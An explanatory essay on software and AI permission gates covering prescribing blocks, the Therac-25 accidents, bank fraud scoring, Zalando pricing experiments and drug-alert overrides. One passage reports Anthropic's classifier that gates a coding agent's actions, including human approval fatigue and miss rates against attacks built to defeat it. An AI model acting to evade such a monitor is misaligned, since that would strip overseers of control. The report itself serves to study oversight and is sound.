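# AI as a Permission Gate on Human Actions, and Who Is Responsible for the Result

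## What a permission gate is

A permission gate is a system that must let a person's action through before the action can take effect. Hospital prescribing software contains many such gates. Suppose a doctor orders daily methotrexate tablets for a patient with arthritis. The software prompts for a cancer diagnosis and will not send the order to the pharmacy without one.

Methotrexate has a narrow margin between a useful dose and a harmful one. Doctors use it to treat rheumatoid arthritis, Crohn's disease, severe psoriasis and some cancers, and outside cancer care patients normally take it once a week. *Trends and variation in unsafe prescribing of methotrexate*, a study of English general practice, reports that the National Health Service convened an inquiry in 2000 after a patient mistakenly took a higher dose every day and died. PSQH's *Call to Action* describes a man who took 2.5 mg daily,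 as the label directed, and died less than a month later.

In this case the doctor is the *initiator*, the person who decides on the action and submits it. The *gate* is the check inside the ordering software. The *override* is the way a blocked order can still go through. For example, the Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP), an American non-profit that collects reports of drug errors, suggests that hospitals remove "daily" from the list of frequencies, so that a prescriber who needs it has to contact the pharmacy.

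Several parties shape the gate's rules, and none of them has met the patient whose order it will block. ISMP recommends the methotrexate block, each hospital decides whether to build it in, and the software vendor's product limits what the hospital can build. One hospital told ISMP that it knew of no way to stop a prescriber from choosing a particular frequency. Retail pharmacies faced a different problem because many of their prescriptions come from outside systems they do not control. The 2026 edition of ISMP's *Targeted Medication Safety Best Practices for Hospitals* still lists accidental daily methotrexate among the errors that continue to harm patients.

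### Advisers, autonomous systems and human approvers

A program that suggests a dose before the doctor decides is an adviser. It may sway the decision, but the doctor can ignore it and still place the order.

Other software can act alone. In January 2026, Nolan's *As Utah gives AI the power to prescribe some drugs, physicians warn* (2026) reported on a pilot in which an AI system from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) reports that the pilot covers 192 drugs for chronic conditions such as hypertension, diabetes and depression, and that physicians review the system's output for the first 250 patients. After that, the system can renew a prescription without a doctor's decision. State and federal law do not ordinarily allow this, but Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reported that Utah waived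 the requirements and that the federal Food and Drug Administration (FDA) signalled that it did not plan to intervene.

In a permission gate, an AI can only let a human's action proceed or halt it, and the human does the rest. This is most easily confused with the reverse arrangement, in which an AI agent (software that carries out tasks in many steps) proposes an action and a human approves it. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a common version, in which the agent waits for explicit confirmation before every potentially consequential action. Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, use the term "trivial monitoring" for setups where the human can only let the machine proceed or halt it.

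Different weaknesses matter when an AI approves human actions instead of the reverse. People who approve a stream of requests stop reading them, a pattern that Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) discuss as "approval fatigue" in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of its permission prompts. In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, the researchers replaced one prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more prompts. An automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands, and its rate did not fall as sessions went on. Anthropic was testing its own product, and the testers may have been less careful than usual because they were not working on their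 own code. These limitations do less to explain why the refusal rate fell within a session.

A machine gate does not tire this way, but it usually has much less information than the initiator about why the action is needed.

### Two ways to be wrong

A gate gives one of two answers, and either answer can be a mistake. For the methotrexate order the possibilities are these:

| | The daily order is a slip (arthritis) | The daily order is right (some cancers) |
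| --- | --- | --- |
| **The gate lets it through** | False pass: the patient may take a fatal dose | Correct pass |
| **The gate stops it** | Correct block | False block: treatment waits while the doctor calls the pharmacy |

How often each error occurs depends partly on the *threshold*, the estimated probability of harm above which the gate blocks an action, and on the *base rate*, the share of submitted actions that are harmful.

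False blocks are also easier to notice than false passes. A doctor whose order is wrongly blocked knows about it within seconds and can complain. After a false pass, the screen looks normal, and any harm may appear weeks later in another department and never be connected to the order. An organisation that adjusts its gate based on complaints will therefore hear mostly about false blocks.

A gate can also make either error even when it applies its rule correctly, because it works from a record of the situation, and that record can be wrong. If the doctor picks a cancer diagnosis from the menu by mistake, the methotrexate order satisfies the rule and goes through.

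### A veto, or a verdict that settles the matter

The prescribing gate is *veto-only*, meaning it can stop an order but cannot start one. The drug reaches the patient only if the doctor orders it and the gate lets the order through. Doctronic's system is different because its approval produces the renewal.

Requiring two approvals lowers the risk of a harmful action. If *p* is the rate of dangerous slips and *m* is the share of them that the gate misses, harmful orders get through at a rate of *p* × *m*. Suppose a doctor makes a dangerous slip in 1 order out of 1,000 and the gate misses one slip in five. Then 1 order in 5,000 is a dangerous one that gets through.

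That calculation assumes that *p* stays where it was before the hospital installed the gate. If the doctor starts to treat a pass as sufficient, reasoning that the software would have blocked anything dangerous, *p* will rise. In the example, a fivefold rise in slips, from 1 in 1,000 to 5 in 1,000, would cancel the whole benefit. The tendency to let an automated cue, or its absence, replace one's own checking is called *automation bias*. It can make the software's approval the only check in practice, even though the software is unchanged and formally has only a veto.

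A veto can do harm even when everyone keeps checking. Adding one can only reduce the number of actions that go ahead, so it prevents some harmful actions and holds up some necessary ones. For example, a gate that cannot start any action can still injure a patient by delaying a drug.

### Stops, and what happens when the gate cannot judge

A *soft stop* is a warning that the initiator can dismiss before proceeding, while a *hard stop* is a block that the initiator cannot lift alone. Feldman, Buchalter and Hayes (2018), in *Health Information Technology in Healthcare Quality and Patient Safety*, write that a call to a pharmacist or a medical specialist, for example, may release a hard stop. *Assessment of Unintentional Duplicate Orders by Emergency Department Clinicians* cites a case in which physicians had to telephone the laboratory to repeat any of more than 1,200 tests. They did so for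 only 3% of the blocked orders.

The term "hard stop" is not used consistently. *Implementation of mandatory opioid prescribing limits in North Carolina* applies it to any alert that the prescriber must answer before moving on, even if the prescriber can answer it without help. Two studies of "hard stops" may therefore concern quite different obstacles. The methotrexate check is itself a borderline case, because a doctor willing to enter a false cancer diagnosis could clear it alone.

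Sometimes a gate cannot reach a decision, for example because the network is down or a value is missing. A *fail-open* gate then lets the action through, while a *fail-closed* gate blocks it.

### Where gates stand

Permission gates can also be used outside prescribing. A bank's model can score a transfer while the customer waits and hold it if the pattern resembles fraud. An alcohol interlock keeps a car from starting until the driver gives an acceptable breath sample, and the flight-control software of some airliners will not pitch or bank the plane beyond set limits, even if the pilot commands it. A gate on a weapon could prevent it from firing after a person pulls the trigger, for instance if the gate detected a protected symbol such as a red cross on the target.

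### From interlocks to software: the Therac-25

The oldest permission gates are mechanical. Nineteenth-century railway engineers linked the levers in signal boxes so that a signalman could not clear two trains onto conflicting routes, and factory machines have long had guards that must be shut before the motor will run. These interlocks test a physical condition directly. Software could test many more conditions at lower cost, and manufacturers began to replace the mechanical interlocks with it.

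The Therac-25 shows how dangerous that replacement could be. Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL) built the machine to treat tumours with either electrons or X-rays. X-ray treatment needed a beam current about 100 times stronger, because a metal filter in the beam's path absorbed much of the energy. A turntable moved the right equipment into place for each mode. If the strong beam was on while the filter was out of position, the patient would receive an enormous dose. Designers of such machines had traditionally used electromechanical interlocks to make sure the turntable was in position before treatment began. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) found that AECL had replaced many of these interlocks with software checks.

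The operator, as initiator, typed in the prescription. The software compared it with the settings made by hand in the treatment room, and if they matched, it displayed "verified" and permitted treatment. On 21 March 1986, at a cancer centre in Tyler, Texas, an operator typed "x" for X-ray where she meant "e" for electron. She corrected the letter, the screen showed "verified" and "beam ready" as usual, and she pressed the key that turned on the beam. But she was practised and quick, and the software could leave its data-entry phase before it had registered every change.

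The machine stopped after a moment with the message "Malfunction 54" and a reading that showed far too small a dose. She pressed "P" to proceed. The prescription was for 180 rads, a unit of absorbed radiation. Later simulations indicated a dose of 16,500 to 25,000 rads, delivered in less than a second. The patient died five months later. On 11 April, the same operator made the same correction while treating a second patient at the centre, who also received an overdose and died within three weeks. The machine gave six patients massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987.

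The "P" key made the Therac-25's "pause" an early soft stop. Faults classed as serious caused a "suspend", which required a complete reset. Other faults caused a pause, which the operator could clear by pressing "P", up to five times in a row. Pauses were routine. A therapist at another clinic reported an average of 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days. The Tyler operator testified that she had become insensitive to them, and that she had been told of "so many safety mechanisms" during her instruction that she thought an overdose was virtually impossible. After an earlier overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, where the operator had also continued through repeated pauses, the Canadian radiation authority told AECL to turn dose-rate pauses into suspends, but AECL instead cut the permitted retries from five to three.

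The software error that killed two Therac-25 patients in Tyler was also present in the older Therac-20. At the University of Chicago, a physicist named Frank Borger noticed that the Therac-20's fuses and breakers tripped whenever a new class of students began using it, sometimes three times a week. He traced the failures to the unusual ways the students edited the prescription. The error was only a nuisance there because the Therac-20 still had independent protective circuits that kept the beam from turning on.

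Hardware that worked independently of the software protected the Therac-20's patients in Chicago. On the Therac-25, the same software set up the machine and checked the setup, so one error could make both fail. In 1987 AECL announced a hardware circuit that would halt the beam after a single pulse of dangerous strength, whatever the software did. Leveson and Turner still warn against blaming the accidents on one coding error. AECL's safety analysis had left out programming errors, and the company had repeatedly told hospitals that an overdose was impossible. Leveson and Turner also write of the software that "there will always be another bug". Independent safeguards have since become harder to find. In *The Therac-25*, a retrospective written thirty years later, Leveson observes that where engineers still use hardware backups, software often controls them.

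### What a learned model changes

Programmers wrote the rules behind the Therac-25's checks and the methotrexate block. Anyone with access can read such a rule and work out which orders it will stop. Engineers instead build a learned model by training it on many past cases, such as payments that later proved honest or fraudulent. Training adjusts the model until its scores separate the two groups well. The model can then score a combination of amount, payee, time and place that no one wrote a rule about.

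Its output is a probability. A payment might score 0.03 or 0.6, and someone has to decide how high a score should make the bank hold it. A blocked customer may also get less help than a blocked doctor. The doctor can tell from the methotrexate rule that a cancer diagnosis is missing, but a score of 0.6 may reflect hundreds of small influences, none of them decisive.

Repair also differs, because a programmer can correct a faulty rule and test the correction, while retraining or adjusting a model tends to fix some errors and introduce others. The Anthropic classifier is an example, though it gates an AI agent's actions rather than a person's. Engineers strengthened it against a set of synthetic attacks and then tested it on fresh ones. The new version caught about half of the attacks the earlier version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the earlier version had caught. The overall miss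 rate fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic cautions that these attacks were designed to defeat the classifier, so the 7% does not describe ordinary use.

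## How a gate decides which actions to block

A bank's gate has to pass, hold or block each payment before any money leaves the account.

### One payment through the gate

Suppose a customer opens her bank's app at nine in the evening and enters £900 for a builder she has never paid before. The bank has to decide whether to block the payment while she waits. Faster Payments, the UK system that handles such transfers, moves money almost at once, and stolen money is hard to get back. Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), carried out for Britain's payments regulator, found that banks recovered only 16% by value of the scam losses they had to reimburse.

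The bank first uses a service called Confirmation of Payee to compare the name she typed with the name on the receiving account. It then considers how £900 compares with her usual spending, whether she is using her own phone, and whether anyone has reported the receiving account. The *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) from UK Finance, the British banking industry's trade association, describes two further inputs, behavioural data on how a person uses the app and shared data that link accounts and payments across many banks. Two companies that sell fraud-detection tools wrote that part of the report.

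A model turns this information into a score. Suppose her payment scores 0.04. If the model is *calibrated*, about 4 in every 100 payments with that score are fraudulent.

The bank in this example uses two thresholds. It immediately approves payments that score below 0.01 and refuses those that score above 0.2. The £900 payment scores between the two, so the bank holds it and either asks the customer about the builder or sends the case to a reviewer. If the answers are reassuring, the bank releases the money.

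Some banks told Frontier Economics that they had replaced simple limits on payment amounts with checks that depend on the type of scam, the size of the payment and the customer's risk. One firm had added machine-learning models and a way to hold riskier payments and release them later.

### Stolen cards and deceived customers

When a thief uses a stolen card, the bank has to work out whether the person paying is the customer. The thief's phone, location or shopping pattern often differs from the customer's. If the bank is unsure, it can contact the cardholder, who will say they didn't make the payment.

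That approach fails in an *authorised push payment* (APP) scam, where a criminal tricks the customer into sending the money. PYMNTS's *Authorized Fraud Puts Bank Intervention to the Test* (2026) points out that the usual checks still work as intended. The customer has the right credentials, confirms the payment and may even come to the branch in person. The bank has to work out whether the real customer has been deceived without realising it.

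Payment details can still reveal some of these scams. For example, a home buyer may try to send a deposit to a solicitor using account details that a criminal supplied. If the name on the receiving account doesn't match the solicitor's, the bank can warn the buyer. UK Finance calls this type of scam "malicious redirection", and it now makes up just under a quarter of APP losses, down from over half in 2020.

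In an investment scam, the money goes where the customer intends. The payee's name matches the account, and a customer who trusts the payee is likely to continue whatever the warning says. Losses from this type of scam, which also includes fake sales and romance fraud, rose 35% in 2025 to £437 million. Part of that rise reflects older scams, because victims can take years to realise what happened and UK Finance counts a loss only when a bank confirms it.

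These scams also often begin with small payments. Romance-scam victims make 9.7 payments on average. The early payments look ordinary and become part of the history the bank uses to judge the later, larger ones.

Sometimes the most important evidence isn't in the bank's data. In April 2025, two customers went to a British bank branch to pay a roofing company £15,000, having already paid it £16,000 by chip and PIN. The two roofers had followed them and were waiting outside in a van. A member of staff called the police, who arrested the roofers on suspicion of fraud. In the data available to a model, the second payment would have had a known payee and a correct PIN. Banks told Frontier Economics that in high-risk cases their specialist teams often have to talk to the customer directly, which they described as "breaking the spell".

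### The cost rule

A threshold should depend on how much each kind of mistake costs. Let *p* be the probability that a payment is fraudulent, *L* the loss from allowing a fraudulent payment and *B* the loss from blocking a legitimate one. Assume for now that correct decisions cost nothing.

If the gate passes the payment, the expected loss is *p* × *L*. If the gate blocks it, the expected loss is (1 − *p*) × *B*, because the block does harm only if the payment was honest. Blocking is the cheaper choice when

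*p* × *L* > (1 − *p*) × *B*

Adding *p* × *B* to both sides and dividing by *B* + *L* gives the rule:

**block when *p* > *B* / (*B* + *L*)**

The threshold for blocking depends only on the ratio of the two losses. If a false pass is 99 times as bad as a false block, the gate should block any payment with more than a 1% chance of being dishonest, including one that is 98% likely to be honest. The same reasoning supports a strict gate on daily methotrexate, where a false pass can kill and a false block usually leads only to a phone call.

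The table shows how far the threshold can move, using average losses per case from UK Finance and an invented cost of £20 for each false block. It also assumes that one block ends the whole scam.

| Type of fraud | Average loss per case, 2025 | Threshold if *B* = £20 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Purchase with stolen card details | £132 | 13% |
| Purchase scam (goods never arrive) | £671 | 2.9% |
| Investment scam | about £14,900 | 0.13% |

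A bank that used one threshold for all three would be too strict with small card purchases or far too lax with large investments. *B* also varies, from the nuisance of a blocked payment for a £15 lunch to the harm of a blocked house deposit on the day of completion, which could make the buyer lose the house.

The rule also gives thieves a reason to steal small amounts, because a small *L* justifies fewer false blocks. Between 2016 and 2025, the average British loss from stolen card details fell from £300 to £132, while the number of cases more than doubled to 3.2 million. UK Finance credits security measures such as one-time passcodes with lowering the average loss.

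### Why most blocks can be wrong

Fraud is rare, so even an accurate gate can stop far more honest payments than fraudulent ones. Suppose a bank screens a million payments, of which 1 in 1,000 is fraudulent, and its gate catches 90% of the fraud and stops 1% of the honest payments. The gate would stop 900 fraudulent payments and 9,990 honest ones.

The gate blocks 900 of 1,000 fraudulent payments and 9,990 of 999,000 honest ones. Of the 10,890 payments it blocks, only 900, or 8.3%, are fraudulent.

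The same result follows from the odds. Before screening, the odds that a payment is fraudulent are 1 to 999. A fraudulent payment is 90 times as likely as an honest one to be blocked (90% against 1%), so a block raises the odds to 90 to 999, a probability of 8.3%. If 1 payment in 100 were fraudulent, almost half of the payments the same gate blocked would be fraudulent.

A gate may be worth having even if eleven out of every twelve blocks are wrong. Suppose each fraud costs 500, so the 900 correct blocks save 450,000. If each false block costs 5, the 9,990 false blocks cost 49,950, and the gate saves about 400,000 overall. If each false block costs 50, they cost 499,500, and the gate loses about 49,500. The gate breaks even when a false block costs about 45.

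The bank does not have to switch the gate off in the losing case, because it can raise the threshold. Suppose that a higher threshold catches 70% of the fraud and stops only 0.2% of honest payments:

| | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fraudulent payments blocked | 900 | 700 |
| Honest payments blocked | 9,990 | 1,998 |
| Share of blocks that are right | 8.3% | 25.9% |
| Net gain if a false block costs 5 | 400,050 | 340,010 |
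| Net gain if a false block costs 50 | −49,500 | 250,100 |

Both columns use the same model. The lower threshold is better when false blocks do little harm, even though more than nine in ten of its blocks are mistakes. The higher threshold misses 200 more frauds, but it is better when false blocks do a lot of harm. Neither the share of fraud caught nor the share of blocks that are correct is enough to choose between the thresholds.

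The invented base rate is close to the real one for British cards. UK Finance puts card fraud losses in 2025 at 0.057% of spending. Including the attempts that banks stopped, the total is a little under 0.2%, measured by value rather than by number of payments.

### What banks stop, and who pays for the mistakes

According to UK Finance, British banks stopped £1.68 billion of unauthorised fraud in 2025, or 70p of every £1 criminals tried to steal. Another £703 million got through. Authorised scams, which these figures exclude, cost customers and their banks a further £576 million.

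Figures for honest payments refused are much scarcer. Frontier Economics could not quantify the harm from obstacles to payment because it lacked robust data. The evidence it did collect came mostly from a few companies with a stake in the issue. One showed it payment journeys of 6 to 16 screens and described a customer who lost access to online banking after a £13 purchase. The company also said the share of customers completing a payment fell by about 10 percentage points after one bank began asking for a card-reader check on first payments to a merchant. Some of those who gave up may have been avoiding a scam, but most were probably ordinary shoppers. Across the whole market, the evaluation found little sign of serious harm, and the use of Faster Payments kept growing.

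The two kinds of mistake also harm different people. After a false pass on a stolen card, the bank usually pays. FF News reports industry research showing that customers receive a full refund in more than 98% of unauthorised fraud cases. Banks and victims share more of the cost of authorised scams. The Payment Systems Regulator (2026) reports that victims got back 88% of in-scope losses, or £316 million, in the 18 months to March 2026, under rules that require banks to reimburse most victims. Frontier Economics puts the figure at 65% because it also counts many losses that the rules exclude, such as payments to cryptocurrency exchanges. Refunds do not cover all the harm. In a survey that the evaluation cites, 85% of victims reported long-term effects.

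A false block mainly harms the customer, whose payment fails, and the merchant, who may lose the sale. The bank loses a little staff time and perhaps some goodwill.

This matters because a bank will tend to count only its own costs when it applies the cost rule. In the million-payment example, suppose that each false block costs 50 in total, of which the bank bears 5. If the bank refunds every fraud, it will prefer the lower threshold, which earns it 400,050. When everyone's costs are counted, that threshold loses 49,500, while the higher one would have gained 250,100.

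A bank that refunds nobody has the opposite incentive, since a false pass costs it little. Britain changed this incentive for banks that receive scam payments in October 2024, when the reimbursement rules made them liable for half of the refund. In the following year, the value of authorised scams sent over Faster Payments was about 21% lower than in 2023. The five firms that had received the most scam money relative to their size cut that rate by 52% to 94%, while the five with the lowest rates cut theirs by at most 23%. One firm that had not belonged to the earlier voluntary refund scheme called the new liability "the main driver behind the investment" in its controls.

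The pattern fits the cost rule, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. The rules applied to every firm at once, so Frontier Economics had no unaffected firms to compare them with. Firms with unusually high rates in one period also tend to have lower rates in the next, whatever they do. UK Finance objects that the evaluation undercounts scams that victims notice late, and Frontier Economics accepts that it cannot yet assess those scams.

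### What a blocked payment leaves unknown

A bank may learn that a payment it allowed was fraudulent if the victim complains, but when it blocks a payment, nobody sees what would have happened. The 9,990 false blocks in the invented example are easy to count only because the example states which payments were honest. A real bank would see 10,890 blocked payments and would have to guess how many were frauds.

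When a card is stolen, the bank can usually find out whether a payment is fraudulent by asking the cardholder if they made it. Asking cannot distinguish a scam victim from a customer who isn't being scammed, because the victim may also insist that the payment is genuine.

The record of passed payments has errors too, because a bank's data show a scam as an honest payment until the victim reports it. A model trained on those data will learn to pass similar payments. Frontier Economics cites a survey in which only half of the victims of authorised scams sought reimbursement, and evidence from a claims company that investment scams take about 18 months on average to come to light. *APP Fraud report 2025* (2025), by a group of British parliamentarians, argues that true annual losses run to billions of pounds, not the hundreds of millions estimated earlier.

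Blocking can make a model's mistakes permanent. If a model wrongly treats payments to a new savings company as fraud and the bank blocks them all, the bank never sees that any were legitimate. It then has no evidence to correct the mistake when it trains its next model. The bank can also overestimate how well the gate works if it counts every blocked payment as a prevented fraud.

One remedy is to release a small random sample of the payments that the gate would have blocked. In the invented example, releasing 1% of them would let through about 109 payments. Around 9 would be fraudulent, at a cost of about 4,500, and the other 100 would be legitimate. This would give the bank a rough but unbiased estimate of how often its blocks are right. However, the bank would have knowingly exposed about nine customers to probable fraud, which is hard to defend even if it refunds them.

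The same problem arises wherever one decision-maker can overrule another. The consultancy Charles River Associates summarises pricing research in which managers change an algorithm's prices and thereby alter the sales data it learns from.

### Two experiments at Zalando

A shop can block decisions at random with much less risk to anyone. *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024) reports two such experiments at Zalando, a large European online fashion retailer that employed three of the four authors.

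Each week, an algorithm uses demand forecasts to set Zalando's discount for each product in each country. Managers who specialise in one part of the range, such as men's outdoor sportswear, can then propose a deeper discount. They may know about a trend the forecasts have missed, but they set the same discount in every country, and some distrust the algorithm. Other managers approve the proposals in batches that can contain thousands of products, and check only the overall level of discount.

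The researchers placed a gate after the managers' decisions. When it blocked a proposed discount, the algorithm's price stayed. The researchers chose at random which groups of products had the gate, so they could use the other products to see what happened when the managers' discounts went ahead. A bank never sees the equivalent outcome for the actions it blocks.

For the first experiment, the researchers ranked the managers' proposals by how their expected profit margin compared with that of the algorithm's price. The worse half covered about 32,000 products in 12 countries, and the researchers blocked those proposals in the treatment group for 15 days without the managers' knowledge. Prices rose by about 30% and revenue fell by 60%, but profit rose by 237%. The percentage increase in profit was so large partly because profit started low, since the managers' discounts were losing money in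 one half of the sample.

The second experiment covered the whole product range, about 650,000 products in eight countries, and lasted 13 days. This time the gate blocked every proposed discount in the treatment group, good or bad. Only about 7% of the product-country combinations had approved changes proposed by managers, and the effects appeared in those combinations. The table gives the results for products with a manager's discount.

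| Discounts blocked | Change in revenue | Change in profit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First experiment: predicted worse half | −60% | +237% |
| Second experiment: all | −38% | −13% (not significant) |
| Second experiment: predicted worse half | −21% | +11% (not significant) |
| Second experiment: predicted better half | −51% | −32% |

Across the entire range, including products that no manager had touched, neither revenue nor profit changed by a statistically significant amount.

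Blocking everything therefore cut revenue on the affected products and brought no clear gain in profit. The effect on profit depended on how the forecast rated the discounts. Stopping those it rated highly reduced profit by about a third, so the managers had known something useful. Stopping those it rated poorly had clearly raised profit in the first experiment. Selective blocking, which stops only the proposals with poor forecasts, can remove many of the bad discounts and keep the managers' best ones. Under the cost rule, a threshold of zero blocks everything and a threshold of one blocks nothing, and Zalando's results favour a threshold in between.

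The evidence for the first half of that argument is weaker than the 237% makes it look. The worse half of the proposals in the second experiment should resemble those in the first, yet blocking them raised profit by only 11%, a gain that could be due to chance. Huelden and colleagues attribute the weak result to a smaller sample, but that cannot explain the whole difference, because the upper end of the margin of error is only about 30%. Percentages calculated from a small profit can vary widely, and the two experiments covered different weeks and sets of countries.

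Two weeks is also a short time to judge a discount. Managers often cut prices to clear excess stock, and the results would not include the cost of clothes left unsold at the end of the season. Zalando's algorithm optimizes profit subject to a revenue target, so a company that needed the sales might not want a gate that cut revenue by 60%.

For payments, Axiom Economics' *Using Behavioural Economics to Understand and Prevent Authorised Push Payments Fraud* (2025) also recommends that banks aim warnings at riskier payments and remove them from safer ones, partly because stopping legitimate payments does harm too. This advice is based on a review of earlier research, not a new trial. A trial would be harder for a bank to run than for Zalando, because a customer whose rent payment is blocked at random may face a penalty from the landlord. When Zalando wrongly blocks a discount, it loses some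 sales, and the manager can propose the discount again the following week.

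## Warnings, hard stops and overrides in prescribing

Wrongly blocking a prescription can seriously harm a patient. Someone with a serious infection, for example, cannot wait a week for an antibiotic. Most prescribing software therefore warns doctors about risky orders but lets them dismiss the warnings, and hospitals reserve outright blocks for a small number of dangerous cases.

### From order to alert

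Suppose a doctor orders the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole for a patient who already takes warfarin, a drug that slows clotting. The software uses the patient's record to check the order against several sets of rules. An interaction rule compares the new drug with the others the patient takes. A dose rule checks the amount and frequency against the usual range, and may allow for age, weight or kidney function. An allergy rule checks whether the drug, or a related one, is on the patient's allergy list. Other rules check for duplicate prescriptions or for drugs that are unsafe in pregnancy.

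Here the interaction rule triggers an alert, because patients who take both drugs are much more likely to bleed. The alert lists the two drugs and describes the danger. The doctor can cancel the order, change it, or override the alert and continue.

Someone at the hospital or the software company has to choose the rules. At Hokkaido University Hospital in Japan, pharmacists entered the serious drug interactions listed on package inserts, according to *Physicians' responses to computerized drug interaction alerts with password overrides* (Nasuhara, Sakushima and colleagues, 2015). The software compares each new order with others from the same visit, orders from other doctors, and earlier prescriptions that are still active.

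Some false alerts come from errors or gaps in the patient's record. Doctors who override alerts sometimes explain that the medication list is out of date, that the patient does not have the recorded allergy, or that a dose rule relies on a weight nobody entered. In *System-Wide, Electronic Health Record–Based Medication Alerts for Appropriate Prescribing*, a pilot trial of alerts for newer anticoagulants, incomplete data caused false alerts in 16 of 243 cases (6.6%).

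### How often doctors override, and how often they are right

Doctors dismiss most of these warnings. *Physicians' Perceptions on the usefulness of contextual information* cites a 2006 systematic review in which clinicians overrode 49% to 96% of drug safety alerts. Override rates have changed little since. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* examined 92,272 orders at one large hospital. The orders set off 7,098 interaction alerts, and doctors overrode 92% of them.

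The usual explanation is *alert fatigue*, in which alerts take up so much time and mental energy that clinicians start dismissing the important ones along with the rest. But a high override rate does not show that clinicians are careless, because a careful clinician will override most alerts if most of them are wrong.

To tell the difference, someone has to go back through the overrides and judge each one. Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed 23 studies of overrides, most of which had pharmacists or doctors make that judgement. The results depend heavily on the type of alert:

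| Type of alert | Alerts overridden | Overrides judged appropriate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Drug allergy | 46–95% | 63–100% |
| Drug interaction | 56–96% | 0–95% |
| Dose | 82–97% | 44–89% |
| Kidney function | 74–97% | 27–88% |
| Risk to older patients | 2–87% | 14–57% |

Differences between doctors alone cannot explain a range as wide as 0% to 95% for interaction alerts. Hospitals also differ in which interactions trigger an alert, and reviewers differ in which reasons for overriding they accept. The reviewers within each study agreed closely, but that shows only that they applied their own criteria consistently.

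The pattern across alert types is more useful, and a much larger study found a similar one. Clinicians in that study overrode nearly 340,000 alerts for hospital inpatients over three years. Nearly all the overrides of duplicate-drug and allergy alerts were appropriate, while most overrides of kidney and age warnings were not, according to AHRQ PSNet's *Medication-related clinical decision support alert overrides in inpatients* (2019), a summary from the US government's patient-safety site. A hospital with results like these could switch off many of its duplicate and allergy alerts and make the kidney warnings harder to dismiss.

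Doctors' overrides can be mostly appropriate and still include dangerous decisions. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* covers 24,849 drug interaction alerts in American primary care practices that had already screened out many unimportant warnings. Doctors accepted 40% of the alerts. Reviewers judged 496 of the overrides and found 68% appropriate. If that share held for all the overrides, doctors accepted 40 of every 100 alerts, rightly overrode 41 and wrongly overrode 19. Some of the wrong overrides put patients at risk of heart damage or a sharp fall in blood pressure. The reviewed overrides came from the 62 clinicians with the highest override rates, so the split across all doctors could be different.

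Only five of the studies Poly and colleagues reviewed examined patient harm, and all five reported more adverse drug events after inappropriate overrides.

An alert that most doctors dismiss can still do some good, because it may stop the few who have made a mistake. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* (Bell, Khimji and colleagues, 2025) found that alerts improved prescribing in 58 of 69 studies. The benefit appeared in 50 of the 56 non-randomised studies but in only 8 of the 13 randomised trials, which suggests that the weaker designs overstated it. Few of the studies measured what happened to patients. A false alert takes a few seconds to dismiss, but it may also make the doctor less likely to read the next one, and studies of a single alert can miss that effect.

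### A block that changed prescribing, and why it ended

If doctors ignore warnings, a hospital can try blocking the prescription. In August 2006, Brian Strom, an epidemiologist at the University of Pennsylvania, and his colleagues began a randomised trial of such a block at two Philadelphia hospitals. It applied to prescribing warfarin with trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, which Strom called "one of the very, very few drug interactions that have been shown to matter", according to Penn Medicine, the university's health system.

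The trial enrolled 1,981 clinicians, nearly all of them resident physicians. When clinicians in the intervention group ordered one of the drugs for a patient on the other, or ordered both together, they saw a message that the system could not process the order. According to HealthExec's *AIM Feature*, they could get around the block by stating that the antibiotic was meant to prevent a particular pneumonia, which mostly threatens people with weak immune systems, or by phoning the pharmacist. The researchers called the block a "nearly hard stop" because these options existed. In the control group, a pharmacist phoned the prescriber after seeing both drugs ordered, as was already the practice.

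The researchers counted a response as desired if the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes. They analysed 342 separate alerts:

| | Nearly hard stop | Usual practice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alerts analysed | 194 | 148 |
| Drug not reordered within ten minutes | 111 (57.2%) | 20 (13.5%) |
| Drug reordered | 83 | 128 |

Few alerts have changed doctors' behaviour as much as this one. But the university's ethics board ended the trial in February 2007, after about six months, because the block had delayed treatment for four patients. Two waited for the antibiotic, and two had an unintended gap in their warfarin. Penn Medicine reports that none of the four was harmed.

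The board had originally objected to the trial because it thought the block was so obviously better that leaving the control group without it would be unethical. It allowed the study only if someone monitored the patients for harm. Without that monitoring, the hospitals might have recorded only the rise from 13.5% to 57.2%.

The trial's definition of a desired response also hid part of the problem, because it included cases where a doctor gave up on a drug that the patient needed.

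If clinicians had dropped the 194 blocked orders at the control group's rate, they would have dropped about 26. They dropped 111, which is 85 more. There were four known delays, or about one for every 21 additional orders dropped. Under the cost rule, the block was worth keeping if dropping those 21 orders prevented more harm than one delay caused. The trial cannot settle that, because its main outcome was what doctors ordered, not whether patients bled. Four delays are also too few to estimate the rate of delays precisely.

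The block could probably have been better designed. It let prescribers proceed for only one common reason for giving both drugs, and every other patient's treatment depended on a phone call. Afterwards the hospitals returned to having a pharmacist call the prescriber. About 300 patients a year still received both drugs, in some cases for good reason. AHRQ PSNet's *Unintended effects of a computerized physician order entry nearly hard-stop alert* (2016) notes that an editorial published with the trial cited unintended consequences like these as one reason hospitals had been slow to adopt electronic ordering.

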